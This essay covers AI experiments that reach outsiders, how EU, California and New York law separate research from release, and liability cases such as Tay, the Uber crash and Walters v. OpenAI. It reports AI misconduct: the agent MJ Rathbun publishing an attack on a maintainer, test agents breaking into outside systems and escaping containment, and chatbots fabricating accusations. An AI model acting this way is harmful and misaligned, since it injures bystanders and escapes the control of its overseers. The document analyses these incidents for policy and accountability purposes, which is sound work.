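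Agents also make it much easier to impose on people. Somebody who wants to write 300 personal letters to charities needs days to do it, which limits how many people try. An agent's operator only has to type a sentence. If each of 300 recipients spends a minute on an email, the experiment takes up five hours of strangers' time, which is tolerable if the experiment is useful. If a thousand hobbyists each run the same experiment, it takes up 5,000 hours, and the later runs teach nobody anything new. A risk that is acceptable when one experimenter takes it may therefore be unacceptable when many do.

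### Precautions that protect outsiders

The most reliable precaution is to keep an experimental system from reaching outsiders until its developer has a good reason to allow it. An operator can limit an agent to an approved list of websites and hold its outgoing messages in a queue. These limits have to be in the software around the agent, because agents can easily misread or ignore written instructions, such as MJ Rathbun's instructions to behave decently.

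When an experiment needs real people, the experimenter can recruit them. A team that wants to know whether agents can improve open-source software could ask a few projects to volunteer, after ruling out matplotlib on the basis of its published policy. It could also rule out online communities with rules against AI, such as the Reddit forum where the Zurich researchers posted in secret.

Having a person approve each message is a reasonable alternative if the agent sends only a few. This makes the experiment somewhat less realistic, because researchers no longer see what a fully independent agent would have done, but they can still read the requests they turned down, which contain most of the same information. A weakness of AI Village's system is that Sage's own staff decide whether a message is valuable to somebody else. Someone outside the project, or a few past recipients, might judge that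 better.

Outsiders also need a way to complain to someone who can stop the experiment. The email Pike received named AI Village and gave its web address, and Sage changed its agents' instructions within about a day of his complaint. Shambaugh had nobody to write to except the agent, and it kept running for six days. He has since called for rules that would make agents traceable to their operators and require platforms to enforce this. An operator might have good reason to stay anonymous to the public, such as fear of harassment, but could still register with GitHub or whichever platform the agent uses.

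Finally, experimenters should keep a record of everyone their systems contact or affect, and tell those people promptly if something goes wrong. The two organisations that hadn't noticed Anthropic's agents could not start checking their systems for damage until the company told them.

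## How the law separates research from release

When an AI system harms someone, its developer's duties may depend on whether the harm happened during research or after a release. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all treat the two differently, but calling a system an experiment doesn't change its category. The category depends on how the developer supplies the system, to whom, and for what purpose.

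### The EU's two research exclusions

The AI Act has two exclusions for research, which last for different lengths of time. Article 2(6), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), exempts systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A lab that builds a model to study how machines learn grammar can rely on this exclusion for as long as it uses the model for nothing else.

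The research exemption in Article 2(6) is narrow. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use to whoever will operate it, or using it oneself. As Wernick and Meding point out, the article doesn't mention placing a system on the market, so it covers in-house research and direct use by a collaborator but perhaps not publication. Research must also be the system's "sole purpose". Under Recital 25, an explanatory passage reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, any other AI system remains subject to the Act even if researchers use it, so a commercial chatbot doesn't become exempt because a biologist uses it to plan experiments.

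Publication could still count as part of research, since machine learning conferences encourage it. Wernick and Meding give both this argument and the reply that a researcher can complete an investigation without uploading anything. The argument seems stronger for code that other scientists need to check a result than for a web demo, which few people need for that purpose.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion applies to companies as well as universities. Under Recital 25, a product of exempt research must comply with the Act like any other once it is released. During the research, developers must still obey other EU law, such as data protection law.

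The second exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions". A company can therefore test a hiring system on invented applicants in its own laboratory without following the Act, but must follow it when testing the system on real applicants.

### When a free release is on the market

Under Article 3, a developer places a system on the market when it first supplies the system for use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. A company's free research preview can therefore count. For general-purpose models, the European Commission's examples, as listed by the law firm Freshfields, include offering a model through a public repository, a phone app or a chatbot on a website.

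The word "first" means that a developer's duties begin with the first release, and a later version that it considers finished doesn't restart them. If Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro after the Act's rules for such models began to apply in August 2025, its duties would probably have begun with the "experimental" version.

Universities have a better chance of arguing that a release isn't commercial. A demo that finds customers for a professor's start-up is probably commercial, but the status of a demo that accompanies a paper is unclear. No court seems to have decided whether academic publication counts as commercial activity.

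Article 2(12) exempts open-source systems unless they are high-risk, involve a prohibited practice, or fall under Article 50, which requires chatbot providers to ensure that people know they are talking to a machine. This requirement may apply even to a student who publishes the code of a simple chatbot.

### Real-world tests of high-risk systems

High-risk systems under the EU AI Act include those used in hiring, education and border control. A developer may test one on real people before releasing it, but only under the conditions in *Article 60* (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

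The developer must first write a plan that covers the test's aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring. It sends the plan to the national authority that supervises products and waits for approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer can treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules out approval by silence. The developer must also register the test in an EU database and have a legal presence or representative in the EU. The test can last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by another six after notifying the authority and giving reasons. Any ethics review that national law requires still applies.

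*Article 61*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also requires people's "freely-given informed consent" before they take part in a test. According to the summary in The Art of Service's *EU AI Act EUAI-Art.61*, the developer must tell them what the test is for, how long it will last and what inconvenience it may cause. They can refuse, or leave at any time without giving a reason.

These rules come closer than anything else in the three laws to treating a release as an experiment on people. They resemble the rules for a drug trial but have two large gaps. "Subjects" are people who take part, so the Act doesn't require consent from bystanders. And most chatbots aren't high-risk systems, so a developer can open one to a million people without a plan, an approval or a time limit.

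### What the 2026 amendments changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026). The amendments left both research exclusions unchanged and so did not give researchers the confirmation that Wernick and Meding had asked for.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act, which governs real-world tests, originally covered only the Act's own list of high-risk uses. It now also covers AI in some regulated products, such as toys. The new *Article 60a* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lets each member state allow similar tests for another group of products, which includes cars and aircraft. A state that does so must adopt a framework for the tests and notify the Commission.

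Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the high-risk duties the most consequential part of the package. For uses such as hiring and education, the deadline moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Tech Jack Solutions' summary of the provisional deal. Lawmakers postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, which had made compliance harder than they expected.

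The rules for real-world tests weren't delayed in the same way. They began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. A company that tests a CV-screening system on real applicants under Article 60 needs an approved plan and the applicants' consent, but a company that sells the same system won't have the Act's high-risk duties until December 2027. Laws on discrimination and data protection apply to both, but until then the AI Act gives a company in a hurry some reason to skip the test and go straight to release.

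### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies only to developers of "frontier models". According to Counsel Stack's copy of the definitions, these are models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. A university with 100 modern AI chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would need about 80 years to reach that threshold.

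A frontier developer that deploys a new or substantially changed model must publish a report with basic facts such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must add a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. They must also publish and follow a safety framework.

A risk is catastrophic under this law if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, committing serious crimes without human supervision, or escaping control. Bard's advice to divers would not have met this definition.

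A developer must publish these reports when it "deploys" a model, which means letting someone outside the company use, modify or copy the model, or build it into other software. The definition excludes access given "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model". This exception clearly covers a company that lets METR or Apollo Research test an unreleased model. Without it, developers would have to publish a report before outside testers could contribute to it.

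A company could try to use the same clause for a public research preview. OpenAI said it released ChatGPT to collect feedback, which sounds a lot like evaluation. The clause also doesn't limit the number of testers.

But the argument would probably fail for a preview open to everyone. Almost every developer collects feedback on almost every release, so if that were enough, the word "primary" would rule out almost nothing and the exclusion would cover most of what the law is meant to reach. A court would probably give more weight to what the company did than to what it called the release. A company would have a good case if it chose its testers, gave them tasks and closed access once it had its results, but not if it advertised the model, sold subscriptions and let people use it for their homework.

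Closed trials with mixed purposes are harder to classify. When Google first gave Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders, it wanted their feedback, but they presumably wanted to defend their systems. Whether that was deployment depends on which purpose was primary and perhaps on whose purpose counts, which the definition doesn't specify. No court seems to have interpreted the clause yet. Courts have had little occasion to, since leading developers now usually publish a system card at launch anyway.

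### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. It would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what they published about it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill, the RAISE Act, that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. The amendments, which she signed in March 2026, removed the prohibition and replaced most of the text with language based on California's law.

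The current version of New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's SB 53, it puts its main duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to publish a safety framework and reports on new models. Its wording follows SB 53 closely, so a company could make much the same argument about research previews, and the argument would have much the same weaknesses.

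New York requires developers to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Its maximum fine for a repeat violation is $3 million, three times California's maximum.

### Duties to test and duties to disclose

SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require disclosure. A large developer has to assess catastrophic risks and follow its own framework, so it can't promise a test and then skip it. But the developer decides what goes into the framework. A developer that sets a low standard, meets it and reports the results accurately has probably complied, even if another company would have delayed the release. These laws require much of what critics wanted from Google in the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was mostly about late publication, but they do much less to address the concern that developers test too little.

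The EU goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing, and to reduce any systemic risks they find. Developers of high-risk systems will also have to test them before release once the postponed duties apply.

The 2026 amendments also ban the release of a system that produces realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, if this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. The ban doesn't apply to work before release. It should lead to more testing of image generators, because a developer can hardly know whether its safeguards are adequate without having people try to get around them. Even a small research group with a public image demo would need to do some red-teaming.

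For an ordinary chatbot below these thresholds, none of the three laws sets a minimum amount of testing before release.

### A university's free web demo

Suppose a university puts a limerick bot on its website, free for anyone to use. The bot is well below the thresholds in California and New York. Even if the university had fine-tuned someone else's much larger model, it probably wouldn't be a frontier developer, because SB 53's definition refers to the computing power the developer itself used or intends to use.

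The EU's position is less certain. Wernick and Meding think that a demo on a website can count as an AI system, and visitors who want a rude poem aren't using it solely for science. The research exclusions therefore may not apply, and the outcome depends on whether the university is engaged in a commercial activity. This makes little practical difference for this bot, because at worst the university has to avoid the prohibited practices and make sure visitors know that the bot is a machine.

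A demo that grades essays or ranks job applicants, however, could be high-risk. The university would then need to know whether it was running a real-world test, which requires approval and consent, or releasing a system that must meet the full duties from December 2027. Legal uncertainty could deter researchers from this kind of project.

### A large developer's research preview

A large company that opens a new frontier model to everyone as a "research preview" has the clearest position of the three. In the EU, even a free preview places the model on the market, and the company must already have evaluated the model and dealt with its systemic risks. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or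 €15 million. In California, the company must publish its report by the time it opens the preview, unless a court accepts the argument about evaluation, which is unlikely.

The company has a stronger case that it is doing research if it starts with a few hundred invited testers. California's exclusion may cover such a test. In the EU the company could argue that it is still testing, but the definition of supply has no minimum number of users, so the argument is weaker if the testers are ordinary customers using the model for their own work.

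### A hobbyist's autonomous agent

The third case is an agent like MJ Rathbun, which ran on other companies' models and published an attack on Scott Shambaugh. Its operator didn't train a frontier model, so SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply to them.

The AI Act may not apply to them either. Article 2(10) exempts people from the duties of a "deployer" (someone who uses an AI system under their own authority) when their use is purely personal and non-professional. A hobby project seems to qualify, but contributing to software that professionals rely on is at least a borderline case.

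It is also unclear whether the operator became a "provider", the Act's term for a developer with duties of its own, by writing the agent's personality file and releasing it under a new name. If so, the duties would be light, because an agent that fixes software bugs isn't on the high-risk list. The main requirement would be to make clear to people that they were dealing with an AI, which Shambaugh already knew.

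Gardhouse and Oueslati (2026) cite this incident in *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* as one of the risks the Act wasn't written to deal with. The companies behind the models may have had duties to assess them, but each company saw only part of what the agent did. Nobody had a clear duty under these laws to test the agent as a whole. Of the three cases, this one did the most obvious harm to an outsider, and the fewest rules apply to it.

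### Whether the EU's exclusion covers the 2026 testing incidents

The Act's exclusion for testing came into dispute in 2026, after agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) sets out the two main legal readings, and Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reports them in more detail.

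Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to argue that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes from a test, and said the law's drafters never envisaged such escapes.

An unnamed Commission official disagreed, saying that the Commission wouldn't enforce the Act during testing, but that if a model escapes and then affects the EU market, "the AI Act becomes enforceable". Bot Mutiny adds that the Commission compares such an escape to a virus escaping from a laboratory, and that the attack on Hugging Face affected customers in the EU.

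Scannell's reading fits the wording better. Article 2(8) excludes testing before release and doesn't make an exception for tests that go wrong. The exception for real-world testing doesn't obviously help the Commission, because the Act defines such a test as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that it complies. An agent that breaks out of a simulated environment isn't taking part in such a trial. The comparison with a virus is a good argument for having a rule about escapes, but it doesn't show that the Act contains one.

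The Commission's second argument depends less on the escape itself. It told Soares that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. On this view, careless containment during a test could breach the duty to assess risk, even if the test itself is exempt. The argument is fairly strong for a model that the company later releases, but weaker for one that it only uses internally. Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI's own report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face incident.

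Andrš argues that such models may still fall under the Act. Apollo Research, which also evaluates models for OpenAI, reads Article 2(8) as covering only the time before any deployment, internal or external, so the exclusion would end once a company's staff started using a model. But Apollo Research also describes a counter-argument that internal use might not fall under the Act at all, because for general-purpose models the Act's scope refers only to placing them on the market, not to putting them into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that there is no clear consensus, because the Act is product legislation and these models hadn't formally become products.

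The distinction between research and release also affects what companies must report. OpenAI told the EU's AI Office about the Hugging Face incident. Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape, in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. California's law would probably not have required a report of the Hugging Face break-in, because its definition of a critical incident covers a loss of control that causes death or injury, catastrophic harm, and a few other cases, such as a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

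The Commission's inquiries haven't settled any of this yet. In October 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the AI Office had begun asking companies for information about security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that she didn't name the companies in that speech, but Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them. The AI Office had found the documents they volunteered insufficient.

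On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December or January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had so far only sent requests and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which is closer to the lifecycle argument than to the escape argument. The Commission also wanted to know whether the agents had reached any EU-based organisation.

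## Who answers when a public experiment fails

When a public experiment goes wrong, people usually want to know who was to blame, who owes an explanation and who has to pay. These can be different people. Moral responsibility depends on what someone could have foreseen and prevented. Public accountability means having to explain a failure to outsiders who can impose consequences, such as a regulator that can suspend a test. Legal liability means a court can punish someone, or order them to pay compensation or stop the activity.

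Microsoft took moral responsibility for its chatbot Tay when it apologised for not foreseeing the attack, but the apology didn't give the people Tay had insulted a right to compensation. The anonymous operator of the agent MJ Rathbun also made a conditional apology, but Scott Shambaugh can't easily sue the operator without knowing who it is. A company can also be liable without being to blame, because some laws make even a careful company pay for harm its product causes.

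### Who could have prevented it

Several parties may share the blame when an AI system harms someone, and each could have foreseen and prevented different things:

| Party | What it can usually foresee | What it can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Misbehaviour that its tests reveal, and kinds of misuse that people have tried before | Train the model against them, monitor its own service, delay the release |
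| Maker of the agent software | That some operators will leave agents unattended with broad access | Require approval for risky actions by default |
| Operator | What this agent is for and whom it may contact | Limit its access, read its messages, stop it |
| Hosting platform | That automated accounts will bother its members | Limit such accounts and act on complaints |
| Malicious user | The harm they intend | Not do it |

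When a public experiment fails, one party's blame doesn't by itself reduce another's. If a burglar robs a bank whose staff left the vault open, the burglar's guilt doesn't excuse the staff.

The operator of the AI agent MJ Rathbun could have prevented the attack on Shambaugh with the least effort, by reading the post before the agent published it. The companies behind the models probably deserve less blame, because none of them could see everything the agent did. The makers of the agent software could have required approval before an agent published anything about a named person, though an operator could have turned that requirement off.

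In many public experiments, one company holds most of these roles. Google built Bard, ran it and decided when to release it to the public, so it had few others to blame.

### Whether hostile users excuse the developer

Microsoft at first blamed hostile users for Tay's tweets, but those users' behavior excuses the company only if Microsoft couldn't reasonably have expected it or couldn't have stopped it without undue burden.

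Microsoft had good reason to expect that people would try to trick Tay into posting offensive messages. In February 2015, a year before Tay, the website Gawker had tricked an automated Coca-Cola account into tweeting passages from Hitler's *Mein Kampf*. Microsoft could also have removed Tay's "repeat after me" function with very little effort.

The defence is stronger when attackers use a new method, or when the only person who sees the harmful output is the one who worked to get it. A user who spends an hour coaxing an insult out of a chatbot hasn't suffered much from it. If the user posts a screenshot that defames someone else, the user deserves most of the blame, but the developer may deserve some if the output was easy to get.

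In practice, developers also can't make hostile users pay for the harm. Many of Tay's attackers were anonymous and each typed only a few sentences, so someone the bot insulted would have struggled to find a person to sue.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

The best-known death in a public test of an automated system happened in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018. An Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. Uber's software was driving, and a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat at the wheel to take over if necessary.

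The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, reported in November 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. It never identified her as a pedestrian, because Uber hadn't designed it to account for pedestrians outside crosswalks. When it detected the danger with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking for a second, as Uber had programmed it to do to avoid reacting to false alarms.

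Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking so that it and Uber's self-driving system wouldn't interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17 of 20 runs.

Vasquez had been looking at her phone on and off throughout the trip, and she looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of its drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight of such tests, and Herzberg's crossing where she did while impaired by drugs. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one some months earlier, and it rarely checked the recordings of its drivers.

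Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB published its findings, the county attorney handling the case said there was no basis for charging Uber. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, and Arizona's governor had suspended the company's tests in the state.

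Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. The term fits Vasquez only partly, because watching the road was her job and she could have done it. But people are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works. Uber could have foreseen that, and it made the problem worse by leaving her alone in the car. The decision not to charge Uber doesn't show that it was blameless, since proving a crime takes much stronger evidence than a safety finding does.

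AI developers often give a person a similar job. AI Village's staff, for example, now approve its agents' emails. If a company had one employee approve a thousand messages a day, that employee would miss some bad ones, and the company would deserve much of the blame for relying on that employee. Herzberg's case also shows why warning the participant isn't enough. Vasquez knew her test car might fail, but her knowledge didn't protect Herzberg, who was a pedestrian.

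### Walters v. OpenAI

A warning to a user helped defeat another person's claim in a case about ChatGPT. In May 2023, about five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT as a research preview, the journalist Frederick Riehl asked it about a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. AEI's *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025) recounts that ChatGPT accurately summarised the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it responded that it couldn't open links, but after he tried twice more, it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling the foundation's money.

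According to Lambert's *Defamation in the AI Age*, Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. Riehl found out within about an hour and a half that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia.

In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, on three separate grounds. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the summary as "actual facts". She relied partly on OpenAI's repeated warnings, but also on ChatGPT's replies to Riehl that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped before the lawsuit began, and on his past experience of it making things up.

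Cason also held that Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a chatbot it knew would make false statements. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* quotes her reply that this rule would make a developer liable for every error "no matter the care it took". Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and he couldn't. Cason counted the warnings among OpenAI's efforts to avoid harm.

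Finally, Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages, and he hadn't made the retraction request that he needed for punitive damages.

The result seems right, because the only person who read the accusation didn't believe it. But the ruling is of little help in harder cases, since Walters would have lost even without the warnings. AEI argues that the ruling gives companies a good reason to warn users and reduce errors, and journalists a reason to check what a chatbot produces. Goldman thought the lawsuit was terrible, but still saw a problem with judging OpenAI by its industry's standards, because a company that large largely sets them.

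OpenAI and Walters had both taken rather extreme positions. Before the ruling, the NYU Engelberg Center's *ChatGPT Might Tell the World You're a Criminal. Can You Sue?* raised the concern that OpenAI's argument would leave people without a remedy even if a chatbot kept repeating an accusation the company knew about. It also argued that Walters's position would make releasing such a chatbot practically impossible.

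### Later cases in Delaware and Munich

A Delaware court considered claims against Google by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist. He says Google's Bard falsely linked him to a white supremacist in 2023 and that he told Google about it publicly. He says that in 2025, after he had sent two letters to Google's legal department, the company's AI tools falsely stated that he had a criminal record and had been accused of sexual assault.

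In July 2026, Judge Adams (2026) refused to dismiss *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*. Google had relied on *Walters* and on its own warnings. Adams replied that the Georgia court in *Walters* had ruled after both sides had gathered evidence, whereas here nobody had yet established which warnings Google had shown to whom. Unlike Cason, Adams didn't think it mattered whether readers believed the statements, because Delaware law requires only that a reader would understand them as defamatory.

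The court let the case continue, and at that stage it has to assume that Starbuck's account is true. Some of that account is weak. He says that false statements about him reached 2,843,917 people, but the figure comes from Google's AI, which he also accuses of making things up. He does say that two people approached him about what they had read, though he hasn't named them.

Google has used a version of the hostile-user defence. In ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative activist, suit says*, a spokesperson said that anyone creative enough can get a chatbot to say something misleading. That would be a good answer if Starbuck had coaxed out the accusations himself and nobody else had seen them, but a poor one if strangers got them by asking an ordinary question or if Google had ignored specific complaints.

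In May 2026, Munich's regional court ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims that an AI-written search overview had made about a publisher (LG München I, 2026). The overview had accused the publisher of running subscription scams, apparently after confusing it with other companies. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement because only Google controls the AI and some of the accusations didn't appear in the linked pages. The publisher didn't have to prove that Google was at fault to get this kind of order.

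Google argued that users know they should check AI answers against the links. The court held that being able to disprove a statement with more research doesn't normally excuse whoever made it. It added that the victim would otherwise have nobody to sue, because the linked websites hadn't made the false claims. The ruling doesn't clearly show whether a warning would have protected Google, because the court found nothing in the overview to suggest that it might be unreliable.

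The ruling may not last. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting it. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) contrasts it with a Berlin decision issued four days later, which treated AI summaries as a digest of other people's websites and not as Google's own commercial statements. The Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, so both courts could be right.

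### Whether a warning to one person should defeat another's claim

A warning to users can affect a claim by someone other than the user in two ways. It can be evidence that readers didn't believe a false statement, in which case the statement did little damage. Cason used it this way, which seems fair. A company could also treat the warning as a kind of permission and argue that it owes nothing once it has told users to be careful. That can't be fair to someone who never saw the warning and agreed to nothing.

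Suppose a chatbot falsely tells 10,000 people that a dentist has lost her licence, and a warning leads 95% of them to check or disregard the statement. The other 500 still believe it, and she may lose patients. The warning reduced the damage, so it should reduce her compensation, but it shouldn't end her claim.

Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, says that customers cancelled contracts after Google's AI falsely reported that the state's attorney general had sued the company. It is seeking more than $100 million. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, a federal judge sent the case back to a state court in January 2026.

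Warnings may also become weaker evidence over time. Tedone (2026), in *One year on, what Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations*, points out that people who trust AI more will check it less, regardless of the disclaimer. A general warning is also inadequate once someone has told the developer about a specific false claim, because the developer can then correct or block it.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

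Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. This "strict liability" differs from defamation law, which often requires proof of fault. The directive covers software, including AI systems, that a company places on the market from 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. If the technology makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

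Bystanders can claim on the same terms as users. A company can't exclude its liability by contract, so OpenAI's "as-is" terms for beta services wouldn't protect it. Blaming a hostile user is also a weak defence, because a company's liability to the victim isn't reduced when a defect and a third party, such as a hacker, both contributed to the damage.

The directive covers only some kinds of damage, mainly death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and the loss of private property or data. It would cover someone in Herzberg's position but not Walters or Shambaugh, because it doesn't cover damage to reputation or purely financial losses.

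A company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge when it released the product or while it still controlled it. The test is what anyone could have discovered, so a company can't rely on its own ignorance or small budget. This defence would clearly have failed for Tay's repeat function. It might also fail for a fault that occurs once in 100,000 uses, because developers know how to run 300,000 prompts, even if few would consider it worth the money. A developer that hosts its own system also has to keep up with new knowledge, since it still controls the product. Member states may limit this defence or remove it for some products.

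The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a model's code and weights under an open licence would normally be exempt. A company that gives a model away to attract customers probably wouldn't be. If a company builds an exempt component into a product it sells, the company, not the volunteers who wrote the component, is liable for its defects.

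Suppose a company releases a chatbot to everyone in the EU as a free research preview in January 2027, and the chatbot gives a novice diver advice that causes a serious injury. The directive probably covers the preview even though it is free. The company could argue that nobody should expect much safety from an experiment. A court may consider how a company presented its product, but according to the directive's preamble, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

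The company's better argument is that bad advice is information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled, under the old directive, that an Austrian newspaper wasn't a defective product even though a column in it had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The diver could reply that a newspaper merely carries advice, while a chatbot is software whose function is to produce it. It is hard to predict which argument would win. An agent that deleted someone's family photographs would be a much easier case.

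Member states must also pass national laws by 9 December 2026 to give the directive effect. Germany's justice ministry published a draft law in September 2025. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as they can. A victim's rights may therefore depend for a while on where the case is heard.

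### Whether liability could replace testing rules

Some people would prefer to rely mostly on courts rather than regulators. If developers had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have a reason to keep testing until further tests cost more than the harm those tests would prevent. Developers also know their systems better than any regulator does, and a detailed rule about chatbots may be out of date within a year.

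Suppose a fault in a release would cause 2,000 people €500 of harm each, or €1 million in total, and a €50,000 test has a 95% chance of finding it. A developer that expects to pay for all the harm will run the test. But if only one victim in 20 claims, the developer expects to pay €50,000. The test would then save the developer €47,500 on average, which is less than the test costs, so the developer has a financial reason to skip it.

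The economist Steven Shavell described this weakness in 1984 when he compared liability with safety regulation. Liability works well when the people creating a risk understand it best, but it works badly when they can escape a lawsuit or can't afford to pay. Both problems are common in public experiments. A hobbyist with €5,000 in savings can't lose much more than that, however much damage an agent does. MJ Rathbun's operator may never have to pay anything, because nobody has identified them.

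Compulsory insurance would help with the first problem, and insurers might demand tests before they covered an agent. Registering operators with a platform would help with the second. But both rules apply before a release, so adopting either means accepting that liability isn't enough.

Money also can't undo some harms. Uber's settlement went to Herzberg's family, but no payment could have helped her. Members of the Reddit forum where Zurich researchers posted AI-written comments lost some of their trust in one another, and it would be hard to put a price on that loss or divide compensation among millions of people. Courts are slow as well. Walters waited almost two years for a ruling, while the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted six weeks.

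Basic testing rules could make liability work better. Walters lost partly because he couldn't show what a reasonable developer would have done. If the law required every developer to test for foreseeable misuse and keep the results, future claimants could show a court which tests a developer had skipped.
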